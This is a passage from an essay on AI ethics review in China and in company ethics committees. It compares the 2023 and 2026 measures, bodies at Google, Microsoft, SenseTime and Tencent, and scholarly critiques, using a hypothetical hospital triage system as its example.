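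The committee or centre now examines six subjects: human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. Privacy had no heading of its own in the draft. The questions are also more specific than in 2023. Reviewers of the triage system would ask how the company selected its training data, whether users can intervene in the system's basic operation, and whether its logs allow a bad ranking to be traced to its cause. These questions are close to the ARCC requirements, but a company now has to answer them before a committee.

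The draft required applicants to assess risks from a system's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final text mentions only its expected application. The company would no longer clearly have to consider in advance whether a hospital might use the triage system to move wealthy patients up the queue, though a committee could still ask about it.

The committee can now approve a project, require changes and review it again, or refuse it. It can no longer approve a project on condition that the company makes changes later, although the Geopolitechs translation has "approval after modification" in this passage. Applicants have three working days to appeal, and if they have good grounds, the committee must decide again within seven.

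The same three kinds of AI project still need a second review by outside experts, but a new exemption could remove many of them from this requirement. Companies can skip the second review for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services that they already have to register or file with regulators, as long as that process covers compliance with ethics. The ministry says this is meant to reduce the burden on companies. Many public chatbots in China already go through such filing, so outside experts may review few of the systems most able to influence public opinion. The exemption does not cover the triage system, because it neither recommends nor generates content.

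Officials are still working out how to apply the 2026 measures. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that trials would begin in provinces with national pilot zones for AI. The same month, a national standards committee published guidelines on the ethical security of AI applications. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes them as China's first comprehensive guidance on ethics across an AI system's whole life cycle.

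### What company committees can decide

Companies set up ethics bodies before any law required them, and gave them very different powers. Cao briefly calls for such committees in his essay, but he doesn't discuss these cases and leaves much undecided, including what powers the committees should have.

In March 2019, Google announced its outside council, a purely advisory body with eight members and plans for four meetings that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google disbanded the council little more than a week after announcing it. An advisory body has little to offer except its members' credibility, so a dispute about one member was enough to end the council.

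According to Google's *AI Governance reviews and operations*, an internal team also carries out ethical reviews of new AI before launch, with help from the company's specialists in fairness, security, privacy and human rights. Reuters reported in 2021 that, after weeks of internal discussion, Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. The staff in those discussions were less independent than the outside council, but they could affect what Google sold.

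Microsoft has a similar process for what it calls sensitive uses. Employees must refer a project for review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The triage system would meet at least two of these tests. Reviewers can require changes. For example, Microsoft released software that imitates a person's voice, but restricted who could buy it and required the speaker's consent. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had also declined to supply facial recognition for a California police force's cars and body cameras.

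SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, set up an AI ethics committee in 2020. In December 2021 the US Treasury restricted American investment in SenseTime, alleging that the company had developed facial recognition that could identify Uyghurs. SenseTime rejected the allegation. SenseTime's *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022) opens its account of the company's ethics work with a chapter on how it organises ethics governance. An outsider would need to see the committee's decisions, not just a description of how the company organises its ethics work, to know whether the committee had ever examined such a product.

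Tencent discloses less about its structure. It refers to "robust internal governance" in its current AI principles, but does not name an ethics committee or identify who can stop a release. It may well describe a committee elsewhere. If its AI research involves sensitive fields, as its work on medical imaging probably does, the 2023 measures require it to have a committee and to register the committee's members and rules with the government.

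On paper, a committee under the Chinese measures is more powerful than Google's council was, because it can refuse a project or suspend it later. But its powers apply to research and development, and the measures include no separate vote on a commercial launch. A company could finish an approved project and sell the result to a kind of customer the committee had hardly considered.

### Whether review works

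Zhao Jingwu (赵精武), a legal scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025) that ethics review can be a formality even when a committee has real powers. He finds that review in China is often an empty exercise, and attributes this to confusion about its purpose, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure vague. He sees review as a judgement about whether a use of technology is reasonable, based on social norms that nobody can be forced to accept.

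Zhao therefore wants to separate two bodies that the 2023 measures treat together. An ethics committee would have a more general role, while an ethics review committee would assess projects and be required only in sensitive fields. Authorities would consider the review committee's findings alongside a security risk assessment when deciding what action to take. The 2023 measures already require a committee only in sensitive fields, so the more original parts of his proposal are the separation of roles and the use of the findings. The proposal would spare companies much paperwork on harmless projects, but someone would still have to define which fields are sensitive.

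A survey gives Zhao's complaint some support. Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao (2026) analysed 313 questionnaires from organisations in China that carry out research and innovation. They found that ethics review was not very effective, that organisations lacked regular training and continuous risk monitoring, and that companies urgently needed to improve. The true position could be worse, because organisations have reasons to present themselves well in a questionnaire. The survey covers science and technology in general, and it appeared before the 2026 measures.

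Cao does not reply to Zhao, but they agree that the burden of governance should depend on risk. To make companies take governance seriously, Zhao would give review a clearer role and make better use of its results, while Cao relies on the threat of compensation. A company that expects to pay compensation if its triage system is defective would want its committee to find the defect first. But it might also prefer that the committee not write down its doubts, since a patient's lawyer could use them in court.

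For the Stanford study *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that company policies had become detached from what teams did. Ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to show results where managers rewarded whatever they could measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising concerns was personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds. Interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they explain how a company can have sincere ethics staff and a weak process. In 2023, for example, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles, but kept its central responsible AI office.

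Parts of Cao's essay address these obstacles, though he does not mention the study. Alignment tests during training would give ethics staff numbers to show their managers, and a named safety lead would give them someone to raise concerns with. Liability would let them describe a risk as a likely cost, an argument that managers focused on launches would understand. None of this would protect an employee who delays a profitable product. The 2023 measures let anyone report a violation to the authorities, which helps a little, but they include no specific protection against retaliation.

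Du worries more than Cao does that profit will turn talk of AI for good into "ethics washing" (伦理漂洗), and wants the public to have more say in how strict supervision should be. The 2023 measures require organisations to publish their review rules and procedures, but organisations have no general duty to publish decisions, and their annual reports go to a government platform. A patient could therefore find out that the triage company has a committee without finding out whether the committee has ever refused anything.

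Lawsuits would not fill this gap. If the triage system made women with heart attacks wait ten minutes longer on average, few of them could prove that the delay had caused their injury, and most would never suspect it. Only someone who could compare thousands of cases, such as a committee with access to the logs, could see the pattern. Cao's liability rule would give the company a reason to avoid mistakes that a victim can prove, but patients would depend on the committee to catch a harm like this one.
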